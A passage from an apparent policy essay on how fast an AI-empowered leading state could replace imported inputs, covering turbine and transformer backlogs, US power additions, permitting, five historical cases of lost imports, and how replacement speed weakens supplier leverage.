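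A new customer's wait for a gas turbine is roughly the orders ahead of it divided by the manufacturer's yearly output, regardless of how long one turbine takes to build. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that the company expected to reach a rate of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. At 20 gigawatts a year, the 116-gigawatt backlog would take almost six years to clear. If output rises steadily between those targets, GE Vernova would clear it around the end of 2030, which fits with its taking reservations for 2031.

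The queue may also overstate demand, since 63 of the 116 gigawatts are reservations and some buyers may drop out. So far it is still growing. GE Vernova now expects at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026).

A state can move ahead of other buyers, as the US government can by using the Defense Production Act to require firms to fill its orders first. If the leader needed 5 gigawatts of turbines a year for new fabs and smelters, it could take a quarter of GE Vernova's output and wait little longer than the turbines take to build. Binder's argument therefore works well for a few essential plants, but other customers, many of them building data centres, would have to wait longer.

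### How fast suppliers can expand

Priority orders don't increase the supply of turbines, so an economy that wanted to expand everything at once would have to wait for suppliers to add capacity, which they plan to do slowly.

| | Large transformers | Large gas turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Typical wait now | 2.5 to 4 years | 5 years or more |
| Wait when demand was lower | 5 to 14 months | About 2 years |
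| Suppliers' own expansion | About 3 years for a new plant | About 4 years for 50% more output |

GE Vernova plans to raise its gas turbine output from 20 to 30 gigawatts, or by roughly 11% a year, mostly inside its existing factories, where it had installed about 325 new machines by mid-2026. Siemens Energy announced its first American plant for large transformers in early 2024 and expects to start production in early 2027. According to Industrial Info's *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*, an extension that will double Prolec GE's output of medium-sized transformers in North Carolina could begin production in 2028.

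Each expansion also depends on suppliers further up the supply chain. The hottest turbine blades work in gas hotter than their alloy's melting point. ASM International (2025) explains that foundries cast them as single crystals, because metal without boundaries between crystals resists heat and slow stretching better. A narrow passage in the mould lets only one crystal grow into the blade. The metal has to solidify slowly, so making more blades requires more furnaces.

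Jet engines need similar castings. Hepher, Singh and Lampert report that in September 2026 GE Aerospace, now a separate company from GE Vernova, announced it would buy the third-largest maker of turbine-blade castings for $12 billion to contain shortages. The purchase secures castings for GE Aerospace but does not by itself increase the world's supply.

Transformers need grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals all point the same way so that the core wastes less energy. The United States has one producer of this steel. New transformer plants also need heavy cranes, drying ovens and high-voltage test halls. Bushings, the insulated connectors on top of a transformer, can take five months to arrive. A large transformer can weigh 400 tons, and North America had only about 30 of the special rail cars that can carry one when the Department of Energy counted them.

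Some of this delay is commercial. Manufacturers that expanded during the housing boom of 2004 to 2007 suffered badly in the crash, and NIAC finds that this has made them wary of expanding again. The last wave of American investment helps explain their caution. Four new or enlarged transformer plants opened between 2010 and 2013, yet domestic plants met about 15% of demand for large units in 2010 and only about 20% in 2024. (The two estimates may not define "large" in the same way.) The owners sold two of the four plants within seven years of opening them.

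Guaranteed orders would remove much of that caution. NIAC suggests that the government act as buyer of last resort and store the surplus for emergencies. Standard designs would also help. Manufacturers build an average of only 1.3 large transformers to each design, and RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* counts more than 80,000 types of transformer in all. One manufacturer told NIAC that standardisation could raise output at its existing plants by a significant factor. AI could draw up custom designs quickly, but switching between products would still slow the factory.

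With guaranteed orders, standard designs and construction robots, a new transformer plant might open in 12 to 18 months instead of three years. Steel would then run short unless steel mills had expanded at the same time. Binder is right that enough capacity would eliminate a backlog, but adding that capacity currently takes about as long as waiting in the queue. His equipment lags of a month or so therefore suit a mature automated economy much better than the first few years of replacement.

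### How much power the United States is adding

American developers added about 53 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned 86 gigawatts for 2026, according to the Energy Information Administration. These totals overstate the increase in supply because they include batteries, which store power without generating any, and half of the 2026 figure is solar. NIAC calculates that 5 gigawatts of solar panels produce as much energy in a year as a 1-gigawatt conventional plant, though many new solar farms do somewhat better. Developers also tend to finish less than they plan. If they completed all 86 gigawatts, the additions would, on reasonable assumptions, supply a little under 20 gigawatts on average, or about 4% of American consumption.

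In Binder's model, electricity output doubles in four to five years. The country now uses about 490 gigawatts on average, so it would have to add around 110 gigawatts of average supply a year, six times what is planned for 2026.

New power stations then have to connect to the grid. The grid operator first simulates how each one would affect the network and decides which lines and transformers need upgrading. Projects that opened in 2023 had typically applied almost five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024). The capacity in the queue was nearly double everything already installed, but most of it will never be built. Only about 14% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023. AI could do the simulations much faster and help weed out hopeless applications, but the upgrades would still need transformers.

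Some builders avoid the grid by generating power on site. GE Vernova sold 61 smaller turbines derived from jet engines in the second quarter of 2026, and data-centre owners increasingly install machines like these. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but buyers still have to wait for the turbines.

Existing power stations could also supply more electricity, because many stand idle except at times of peak demand. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if the new users gave up 0.25% of the energy they could otherwise use in a year. This would require little new construction, although some places would still need local upgrades. AI data centres can postpone some of their work for a few hours, but smelters are less flexible because the metal in their pots begins to freeze if the power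 is off for several hours.

### Competition between AI and new industry

American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and a Berkeley Lab report from December 2024 projected that they would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. Their average demand would then grow by 3 to 9 gigawatts a year, which could take up to half of the new supply.

An aluminium industry would also need a lot. The United States has usually imported 3 million tonnes or more of unworked aluminium a year, mostly from Canada. At about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne,

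3,000,000 × 15 = 45,000,000 megawatt-hours a year

That is 45 terawatt-hours a year, or a steady 5.1 gigawatts, about 1% of the country's consumption. A large smelter producing 750,000 tonnes a year would need 1.3 gigawatts around the clock. Fabs use less, typically a few hundred megawatts at most.

In an open market, a data centre would usually outbid an aluminium smelter for electricity. At $40 a megawatt-hour, the electricity needed to make a tonne of aluminium costs $600. At $100 it costs $1,500, which is half to three-quarters of the metal's price in most recent years. A one-gigawatt AI data centre paying $100 would spend at most about $0.9 billion a year on electricity, but its chips and buildings cost tens of billions, and the chips will be out of date within about five years. Its owner would rather pay double for power than leave the data centre idle. In early 2026 Century Aluminum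 sold its closed smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, to TeraWulf, a data-centre developer that wanted the site's grid connection.

A government could reserve power for smelters, but that power would then be unavailable for the AI computing that is supposed to let the leader rebuild its industries so fast. The conflict is manageable if the leader is selective. Replacing all of its aluminium imports and running ten new fabs might together take 6 to 8 gigawatts, less than half of what developers planned to add in 2026. The conflict would be much more serious if the leader tried to expand every industry at Binder's pace.

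### What federal reviews take and what exemptions save

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must examine the environmental effects of a project before it approves or funds it. Most projects need only a short check. About 1% need a full environmental impact statement, but these tend to be the big mines, power lines and subsidised factories that a leading state would want. The Council on Environmental Quality, part of the White House, found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took a median of about 3.5 years. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023. The council's median for 2024 was 2.2 years, though the two medians do not cover quite the same steps.

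Since 2024 Congress and the government have also exempted some projects or sped up their reviews.

| Date | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Congress exempted many subsidised chip plants from federal review, including those whose builders started by the end of that year | Intel, already building in Ohio, postponed its first fab there to 2030 or 2031 |
| April 2025 | The Interior Department introduced emergency reviews of about 14 or 28 days for energy and mineral projects | It approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah in May, and the owner broke ground in November |
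| From May 2025 | The Energy Department issued emergency orders to keep old power stations open | Some coal and gas plants due to close kept running |
| July 2025 | A presidential order told agencies to speed up approvals for large data centres | States and local governments kept their own powers |

Reviews have clearly become shorter, but there is less evidence that projects finish sooner. Intel's delay in Ohio was commercial, so the exemption could not prevent it. Velvet-Wood is an old mine its owner wants to reopen, and it needed more than federal approval. The emergency power orders preserved existing capacity but added none. Large plants also take years to build, so most of these measures have not had time to take full effect.

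Micron, an American maker of memory chips, announced two new fabs within a month of each other in 2022. It broke ground that September in Idaho, where it already had a site. In New York it chose empty land with wetlands, and it did not break ground until January 2026, after a joint federal and local review. The exemption for chip plants did not cover the New York project because construction had not started by the end of 2024, and state law would have required a review anyway. Micron also had business reasons to build in Idaho first, so the review probably does not explain the whole difference.

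A permit review need not delay a project if it happens while the builder is waiting for something else. If a builder orders a turbine for delivery in five years, a two-year review that starts the same day adds no delay. If the leader solved its equipment shortage, permits would delay construction more than they do now.

### Can a determined government waive the rest?

Binder assumes that AI-led growth would eliminate regulatory delay, which has a precedent in American law. In 2005 Congress let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement that would slow the construction of barriers on the Mexican border, and it limited court challenges almost entirely to constitutional claims. Successive secretaries have used this power to waive dozens of laws at a time. Congress could pass a similar law for fabs and refineries. The Supreme Court has also made ordinary environmental reviews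 easier to defend, ruling in May 2025 that judges should largely defer to agencies on what those reviews must cover.

But a waiver doesn't give the government the land it needs to build on. Much of the land along the Texas border is private, so to build the border barriers the government had to negotiate with the owners or take them to court. The builder of a power line has the same problem with every property the line crosses.

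Lawsuits take years even when the government wins. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, examined environmental cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the agency's decision and the end of the case, and agencies won about 80% of the time. In 2014, Congress approved a land exchange needed for the Resolution copper project in Arizona, but opponents, including the San Carlos Apache Tribe, were still fighting it more than a decade later. In August 2025, an appeals court temporarily blocked the transfer the day before it was due.

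States and local governments are harder still for Washington to overrule, because they decide on zoning, water and most power lines. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Even Texas, which is known for letting builders move quickly, paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. Most of Texas runs on its own grid, which is largely outside federal regulation, so the federal government had few ordinary ways to lift the pause. A pause like this might leave more power for a refinery or a smelter, but it would slow the AI computing that the leader was counting on.

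Congress could take more of these decisions away from the states. It did this long ago for interstate gas pipelines, whose builders can use federal approval to take private land. This would probably be easier during an embargo than in peacetime, when voters near the site face the noise and the power bills but see no emergency. A leading state that wanted to replace its imports quietly, before provoking anyone, would have to seek consent without a crisis to point to.

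### China's speed

China added more than 500 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity in 2025, about ten times as much as the United States. It also builds power lines quickly. The line from Changji in Xinjiang to Guquan in Anhui is more than 3,000 kilometres long and took about three years to build. In the United States, the developer of SunZia, a roughly 900-kilometre line between New Mexico and Arizona, first applied for federal permission in 2008 and could not start construction until 2023.

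The Chinese authorities control the land, the grid companies and most of the banks, so one decision can settle questions that an American developer has to negotiate separately. Courts rarely stop a project that the central government wants. Chinese firms also have trained crews and busy equipment factories because they have built so many power lines and substations one after another. An American government could waive its laws in a week, but building up the same workforce and suppliers would take years unless robots could do the work.

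China has not moved as quickly on large gas turbines, which its own manufacturers are still developing. It is one of the three largest sources of demand for gas turbines, according to the Mitsubishi executive interviewed by S&P Global, but a Chinese power company that wants the most efficient ones has to deal with the same few foreign manufacturers as everyone else.

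## How quickly countries have replaced lost imports before

Nobody has rebuilt an industry with very capable AI and robots, so the replacement times given so far for fabs, mines and machinery are estimates. But countries have lost important imports before and had to manage with ordinary engineers and workers. Five cases cover a fair range: rubber in the United States after 1941, rare earths in Japan after 2010, chipmaking chemicals in South Korea after 2019, and gas in Europe and airliners in Russia after 2022.

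### American rubber

Of the five cases, the American rubber shortage most resembles losing a chokepoint supplier, because hardly anyone outside South-East Asia had rubber to sell. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (Field, 2023) puts the loss at 97% of supply after Japan overran the region in early 1942. Tyres took 70% of the country's rubber and had no satisfactory substitute. The stockpile peaked that April at 634,000 long tons (about 644,000 tonnes), less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

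Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber. Germany made a kind called Buna-S from butadiene and styrene. American firms made styrene, but none made butadiene commercially because it had no other use. Standard Oil of New Jersey had been urging the government to support synthetic rubber since 1939. Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending, doubted the need and cancelled the programme in February 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, no one had started building a butadiene plant. In January 1942 officials set a target of 400,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year and soon raised it.

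According to the Polymer Science Learning Center, Buna-S output was about 3,700 tons in 1942, 182,000 in 1943, 670,000 in 1944 and 756,000 in 1945. Reaching large-scale production therefore took about two years from the decision to produce it.

Until then the country had to live off its stocks and use less. Baruch, Conant and Compton (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, calculated that military and other essential needs would exceed the supply of natural rubber by 211,000 tons before 1944. They recommended petrol rationing and a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour. The country had plenty of petrol, and the only purpose was to make tyres last longer. On Field's figures, total rubber consumption in 1943 was 293,000 tons below its 1941 level, so lower use did more to close the gap that year than the 182,000 tons of Buna-S. Civilian use fell by more than the total, because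 the armed forces' needs were growing.

Synthetic rubber never fully replaced the natural kind. Manufacturers had to blend the two in almost all products, and aircraft tyres needed pure natural rubber. By the end of 1944 the natural stockpile had fallen to 94,000 tons, and in 1945 officials forecast that it would run out in 1946 if the United States had to invade Japan. Field thinks the shortage probably ruled out an invasion of France in 1943, though the Allies had other reasons to wait, including a lack of landing craft.

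Accounts of the cost differ. American Affairs puts the 51 plants at about a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while NIST says the rubber programme cost as much as the atomic bomb. Both may be right. The plants cost about $700 million to build and, at the peak, about $2 million a day to run. Two years at that rate would bring the total to about $2.2 billion, close to the cost of the bomb. The rubber also cost more than natural rubber had before the war. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* gave the wartime price of Buna-S as 36 cents a pound, while natural rubber had averaged nearer 10 cents in peacetime.

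### European gas

In 2021 Germany got 55% of its gas from Russia. Russia began to cut deliveries sharply in June 2022 and shut the main pipeline at the end of August.

Economists had argued about this possibility since March. One group predicted that a cutoff would lower German output by 1 to 3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business groups predicted 6 to 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compares these forecasts with what happened. German output grew by nearly 2% in 2022 as a whole, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

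Their figures for July 2022 to March 2023 show that Germany's gas supplies from Russia fell by an amount equal to 41% of earlier consumption. Extra imports from other countries, about half of them from Norway, equaled 33% of that consumption. Users cut their consumption by 20%, with industry using 26% less gas and households 17% less. Together, the extra imports and lower consumption more than covered the loss, so Germany could also put more gas into storage.

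Hardly any of this was new production in Germany. Much of the extra gas was liquefied natural gas that European buyers drew away from other countries by paying very high prices. Pakistan and Bangladesh could not match those prices and had power cuts. Germany opened its first import terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, in December 2022 after about seven months of construction. That was fast, helped by a law that waived the usual environmental assessment, but the terminal is essentially a leased ship moored at a jetty. That winter, Germany's new terminals supplied gas equal to only about 3% of the country's earlier consumption.

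Moll and colleagues stress that even a very small ability to substitute greatly reduces the damage. In their example, gas makes up 1% of costs and the elasticity of substitution is 0.05. A 20% fall in gas supplies then lowers output by 2.7%, compared with 20% if no substitution were possible.

Their formula gives a much worse result for larger losses. If Germany had lost 41% of its gas and found no other suppliers, output would have fallen by about 25%, and a 90% loss would have lowered it by 87%. The true elasticity was probably higher than 0.05, which would make both figures too pessimistic. Even so, Germans could adapt at home fairly cheaply largely because foreign suppliers had already halved the shortfall.

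The group that predicted a fall of 1 to 3% was right about the total, although two of its members, Moll and Schularick, are judging their own forecast. They admit that nobody can observe how much Germany would have grown without the cutoff. But output in the most energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20%, and real wages fell sharply in 2022. The wider collapse that BASF feared did not follow, partly because firms could import products that take a lot of gas to make. BASF itself cut ammonia production in Germany and imported ammonia.

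The rest of Europe adjusted in much the same way. Extra imports replaced about two-thirds of the lost Russian gas, and consumption in the European Union fell by 18%.

### Korean chemicals and Japanese rare earths

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each export of three chemicals to South Korea. Hydrogen fluoride cleans and etches wafers, photoresist records the pattern in lithography, and fluorinated polyimide goes into displays. The licensing requirement was much milder than an embargo. Kwon reports in *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports* that one Japanese firm resumed shipments of high-purity hydrogen fluoride in January 2020.

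South Korea replaced much of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about a year. ETNews reports that imports from Japan fell from $36.3 million in 2019 to $9.4 million in 2020. Korean firms such as Soulbrain developed their own high-purity versions. A Wonik official told Aju Daily in 2019 that his company would finish testing hydrogen fluoride gas that year, for Samsung to use in 2020.

Part of this was only a change of supplier. ETNews reports that Korean chipmakers also turned to China, the largest source of the raw hydrogen fluoride that other countries purify. But South Korea's total imports of the chipmaking grade more than halved between 2018 and 2020, according to figures in Asia Economy's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. The total would probably have fallen much less if Korean firms had just swapped Japanese supplies for Chinese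 ones.

South Korea has found photoresist much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride. In the first five months of 2020, its imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by 86% while those of photoresist rose by 34%, according to Asia Economy's *A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization*. SemiMedia (2025) puts South Korea's reliance on Japanese photoresist at 93% in 2018 and still 65% in 2024. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) says South Korea built up domestic industries to decouple from Japan, which is roughly true of hydrogen fluoride but not of the other chemicals.

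In September 2010, after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China reportedly stopped exporting rare earths to Japan for about two months. China denied this, and Japanese port records show no clear drop in imports. But China supplied nearly 90% of Japan's rare earths, and it had also cut its total export quotas by about 40% that year. By mid-2011 the prices of some rare earths had risen more than tenfold.

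Japanese manufacturers' fastest response was to cut their use of rare earths, for example by recycling the powder that polishes glass. The Japanese government set aside about 100 billion yen ($1.2 billion), and in 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to put $250 million into the Australian producer Lynas in return for future supplies. Lynas's plant in Malaysia started up around early 2013 but took a few more years to run steadily. Eugene Gholz, an American political scientist, argued in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014) that ordinary market responses, including lower use, new mines and exports that got around China's quotas, had ended the crisis.

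By the late 2010s Japan had reduced the share of its rare earths that it bought from China to about 60%, but the reduction was almost entirely in light rare earths. Lynas did not separate its first dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, until 2025, so Japan spent nearly 15 years without a large alternative source of the heavy ones.

### Russian airliners

Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned the sale of airliners, spare parts and servicing to Russia. The Russian government estimated that foreign models carried about 95% of the country's passengers. That June, it adopted a plan for Russian factories to deliver about 1,000 airliners by 2030.

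Russia already made the Superjet, a regional aircraft with a partly French engine, and was testing a larger aircraft, the MC-21, for which it had developed its own engine. But both contained many Western systems, and engineers had to replace about 40 on the Superjet alone. Prototypes of the fully Russian versions did not fly until spring 2025. The plan had called for first deliveries in 2023 and 2024, but neither aircraft had entered airline service by the end of 2025. The Russian MC-21 is also reportedly almost six tonnes heavier than the original and has about a quarter less range.

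Russian airlines still carried about 111 million passengers in 2024, much the same as in 2021. They kept hundreds of Airbus and Boeing aircraft leased from foreign owners, and stripped some to repair others. They also bought parts through middlemen in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Reuters found at least $1.2 billion worth of such parts in customs records for May 2022 to June 2023. Airliners, like lithography machines, last for years after the supplier stops selling them, so Russia has had time to try to build its own, though its fleet is getting older.

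### The five cases compared

| Case | Share from the lost supplier | Did the country know the process? | Time to meet essential demand | Cost | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rubber, 1942 | 97% | Mostly, but one main route to butadiene was untested | About 2 years, and only with natural rubber from stocks | $700 million for plants, plus up to $2 million a day | Lower use and stocks, then domestic production |
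| Japanese rare earths, 2010 | Nearly 90% | Yes, but Japan had no ore to mine | Months for the worst shortages, 3 to 5 years for new light supplies, about 15 for heavy ones | About $1.2 billion of public money | Lower use, then an Australian supplier |
| Korean chemicals, 2019 | 42% of hydrogen fluoride imports, 93% of photoresist | Largely for hydrogen fluoride, much less for the best photoresist | About 1 year for hydrogen fluoride; photoresist still mostly Japanese in 2024 | 7.8 trillion won ($6.5 billion) promised over seven years, for about 100 products | Domestic and Chinese hydrogen fluoride; continued imports of photoresist |
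| German gas, 2022 | 55% | Not needed | Less than a year | Gas rose from about 1% to 4% of national spending at the peak | Other suppliers and lower use |
| Russian airliners, 2022 | Aircraft that carried about 95% of passengers | Partly | Flights continued; no fully Russian airliner in service by the end of 2025 | Billions of dollars, with no reliable total | Existing aircraft and smuggled parts |

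Only the United States replaced most of a lost import with its own production, and it still needed some of the original material. South Korea partly did so for hydrogen fluoride. Germany and Japan mainly changed suppliers and used less. Russia is still trying to replace its lost imports.

### What made some cases quicker

How soon a shortage eased depended most on whether the country could buy from other foreign suppliers. Germany had enough gas within months because Norway and exporters of liquefied gas could sell it more. The United States also looked for other foreign sources of rubber but found very little. Latin America provided about 5% of the rubber the country used in 1943.

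Moll and colleagues suggest that the German experience holds lessons for a conflict over Taiwan, because people underestimate how well market economies adapt. That may be true of most goods, but if ASML stopped selling EUV machines, a leading state could not buy them from anyone else. Its position would be more like that of the United States in 1942.

Simple products were also easier to replace. Norwegian gas burns in the same boilers as Russian gas. Hydrogen fluoride is a single compound, so a new supplier mainly has to make it pure enough. Photoresists are harder to replace because each is a secret mixture, and a chipmaker has to adjust its process to each new one. An airliner manufacturer has to combine many new parts and then prove that the plane is safe. The Korean comparison exaggerates the difference a little, since Japan kept licensing photoresist exports and Korean chipmakers had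 less reason to replace them.

The rubber programme is the best test of whether a known process helps, because it used two methods at once. Plants could make butadiene from alcohol by a method chemists already understood, or from petroleum by a largely untested one that Standard Oil preferred. The three big alcohol plants opened between February and August 1943 and produced far more than their planned capacity. The three largest petroleum plants opened almost exactly a year later and produced less than planned. By June 1944 the alcohol plants had made about three-quarters of the country's butadiene.

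Besides being familiar, the alcohol plants were simpler and needed fewer scarce valves and pumps, and whisky distillers could switch much of their capacity to industrial alcohol. Russia's experience also shows that broad knowledge is not enough. The country has built airliners for a century but had not made these particular systems.

By these standards, gallium would be one of the leader's easier imports to replace, and EUV machines would be among the hardest.

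### Where AI might have saved time

In all these cases, humans did the research and labour. A leading state with very capable AI should be able to replace imports faster where people spent the time on design or building, but not where they had to wait for something else.

The fastest part of the rubber programme would have been hard to speed up. In May 1942 officials gave alcohol a much larger share of butadiene production, and in August builders started on the rubber units of an alcohol-based plant at Institute, West Virginia. Nearly 7,000 men worked there day and night, seven days a week, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, and the first rubber left the plant on 31 March 1943, about ten months after the May decision. Robots might have saved a few of those months, but not by adding night and weekend shifts, which the builders already worked.

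AI could have done more for the petroleum plants, whose engineers were scaling up an unfamiliar process. Good simulations might have helped them find problems before they built anything. A good adviser might also have told the government to rely on alcohol from the start, which could have saved up to a year without any new technology.

A lot of the delay was political. In September 1940 officials warned President Roosevelt that synthetic rubber plants would take 18 months to build, but the government did not approve a large programme until January 1942. Baruch and colleagues blamed the delay partly on indecision and quarrels between agencies. AI could have made the warning more precise, but Jones had heard it and didn't believe it.

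Another attempt failed because the plant grew too slowly. Guayule, a desert shrub, contains natural rubber that is good enough for most uses. In 1930 Major Dwight Eisenhower recommended that the government pay farmers to grow 400,000 acres of it. Congress did not fund the crop until March 1942, and guayule takes four years to mature, so it made almost no difference to the war. Better plant breeding might eventually shorten that time, but once planting had been delayed until 1942, more planning or labour could not have produced a mature crop by 1943.

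In the later cases, AI would probably have helped Russia most. Separate teams of AIs could have redesigned all 40 of the Superjet's foreign systems at once. Russia would still have had to build and test each one, then fly the whole aircraft in ice, heat and strong winds before regulators would certify it. With AI, South Korean firms might have purified hydrogen fluoride sooner, but chipmakers would still have had to test it on wafers. Germany lacked gas and ways to deliver it, and AI could have done little about either in one winter.

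### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

Five cases are too few to give a reliable average, and people are more likely to write about successes. American Affairs calls the synthetic rubber programme one of the most successful industrial policies in US history. Field complains that such accounts make the programme look almost effortless.

The other attempts to replace Asian rubber are much less famous than the synthetic rubber Buna-S. Henry Ford spent 17 years trying to grow rubber in Brazil, where leaf blight attacked his trees, and his company lost about $20 million. During the war the United States signed agreements with 26 Latin American governments to buy wild rubber. Forecasters expected 120,000 tons in 1944, but only 33,000 arrived. Farmers eventually ploughed under most of the wartime guayule, a shrub grown for its rubber. A history that covered only Buna-S would greatly overstate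 how often replacement works. China's long struggle to make its own lithography machines is a rare slow attempt that gets a lot of attention while it is still under way.

Other gaps in the record are harder to correct. If a country gives in to a supplier's threat, it never tries to replace the import, so there is no replacement time to measure, and the record makes replacement look easier than it is. Hardly anyone writes about a firm that finds a new supplier in a few weeks, which makes replacement look harder than it is.

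Attempts to replace imports can also end when foreign suppliers resume sales. Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions* reports a Japanese newspaper's view in 2022 that South Korea's efforts had stalled and its imports from Japan were rising again. The American company that had reopened the Mountain Pass mine went bankrupt after rare-earth prices fell from their 2011 peak. The slow progress in both cases therefore reflects weak incentives as much as technical difficulty. A leading state under a lasting embargo would have a stronger reason to finish replacing its imports, and its new producers would not have to compete with the old supplier in the domestic market.

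## What replacement speed does to interdependence as a restraint

A supplier's threat to cut off inputs restrains the leading state only while that state could not outlast the cut-off. The fifth premise is that the leading state can gain the ability to outlast one before its suppliers do anything effective in response. The restraint would start to weaken as soon as both sides expected AI to speed up replacement, well before any new factory opened.

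Suppose that losing a certain input would reduce the leader's annual output by 5%, that it has one year's supply in stock, and that replacement would take ten years (the figures are invented). A cut-off would then reduce output for nine years, for a total loss of 45% of a year's output. If the leader's engineers become convinced that AI and robots could do the job in three years, the expected loss drops to 10% at once, before the leader has ordered any machines. If it then works on the replacement for two years before starting a dispute, its stock will cover the remaining year and a cut-off will cause no loss of output.

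These expectations can also be wrong. A government that expected replacement to take three years but needed eight would lose 35% of a year's output, and it might discover its mistake only after provoking the embargo.

### How much restraint there is to lose

Most suppliers have little leverage over the United States to begin with. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) uses a model of 80 economies to calculate what each pair of countries would lose if they stopped trading with each other. In all 79 of its pairings, the United States would lose a smaller share of its economic activity than its partner would. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth, and the United States would lose about 1% or less in either case. But the model divides each economy into only 50 industries and lets buyers turn to other suppliers in the same industry, so it probably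 understates the harm a chokepoint supplier could do. The results also cover only one pair at a time, and several suppliers acting together would do more damage.

Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* examines whether ASML gave the Netherlands bargaining power. The post previews a forthcoming paper based on interviews with senior former US and Dutch officials who took part in talks between 2022 and 2024. Washington wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling its better DUV machines to China. It began by restricting its own firms' sales, which one American official called a down payment, and Dutch controls did not take effect until months after the two governments reached a deal. The governments had agreed this timetable in advance, so it is weak evidence of Dutch leverage. The Dutch also revoked licences for extra shipments soon after the Americans found out about them.

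The United States could have imposed the controls without Dutch consent by using its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. One official called the rule a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked why the government had not used it, former US officials mostly cited the value of alliances. Some had worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, but none mentioned Dutch retaliation.

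Dylan concludes that a supplier needs a product the leading power cannot easily replace, less to lose than the leading power from a cut-off, and the ability to withstand retaliation. ASML clearly has only the first, while China comes closer to having all three. When China suspended its newest mineral controls in November 2025, the United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a recent extension of its own export controls.

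The Dutch case is a limited test because the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American buyers, so officials had little reason to weigh that possibility. The Netherlands might take much larger risks if its own security were at stake. But if alliances restrained Washington more than dependence on ASML did, replacing ASML's machines would remove less restraint than the argument implies.

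### Promises that a rising state may not keep

A leading state that expects to become independent could promise to treat its suppliers well afterwards. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why the suppliers might not believe that promise. When power is shifting towards one state, that state would like to prevent a war by promising its rival future concessions, but once it is strong it has no reason to make them. The rival can foresee this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

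The danger depends on how large and how fast the shift is. Suppose that both states are patient and fighting would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing. In Powell's model, the declining state prefers to fight if its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points between one round of bargaining and the next. A 50-point shift in one round would be enough, but not if it were spread evenly over ten rounds, because the states could adjust their deal a little each time. By the same logic, a leader that needed ten years to replace an input would alarm its supplier less than one that needed two.

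War settles the dispute for good in Powell's model of preventive war, but an embargo leaves it open, costs both sides money, and gives the leader another reason to replace foreign inputs quickly. A supplier therefore gains from acting early only if it can trade its temporary leverage for something lasting, or can slow the leader down long enough to matter.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss the similar problem of how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Penalties for breaking a promise may lose their force as the economy grows. A $500 billion penalty would be serious today, but after the economy had doubled five times, it would matter about as much as a $16 billion penalty does now. Governments and their aims also change. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether the United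 States will gain such an advantage or would want to abuse it, because even modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. A promise to keep buying from a supplier has the same weaknesses, though the stakes are usually lower.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in his theory of trade expectations that a dependent state tends to stay peaceful while it expects trade to continue, and becomes more willing to fight when it expects to lose access. In his example from a roundtable with McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), trade raises a country's output from 100 to 110, but a later cut-off would lower it to 85. He counts the whole gap of 25 as the country's dependence. One reviewer objected that the country could rebuild its lost industries and return to 100. Copeland answered that this would be little comfort if its rivals had meanwhile grown to between 115 and 130.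 In his account, Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because it expected to fall behind after losing American oil, even if its economy recovered.

Faster replacement strengthens the reviewer's objection, but Copeland's answer also becomes stronger when growth is faster. If a rival's economy doubled every year, a leader whose economy did not grow for one year would lose half its size relative to that rival.

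Copeland also describes a trade-security spiral, in which each state's attempts to protect itself make the other expect less trade. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, points out that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the periods before them, which leaves out rivals that traded and stayed at peace. Monteiro and Debs (2018) add in *An Economic Theory of War* that work like Copeland's does not trace expectations about trade to objective features of the international system. Replacement time could be one such feature, since outsiders can at least estimate it.

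### How long a stockpile lasts

A stock runs out sooner in a growing economy. If use starts at 1 unit a year and grows at a continuous rate g, total use over T years is (e^(gT) − 1)/g. A stock equal to S years of initial use therefore lasts

T = ln(1 + gS) / g

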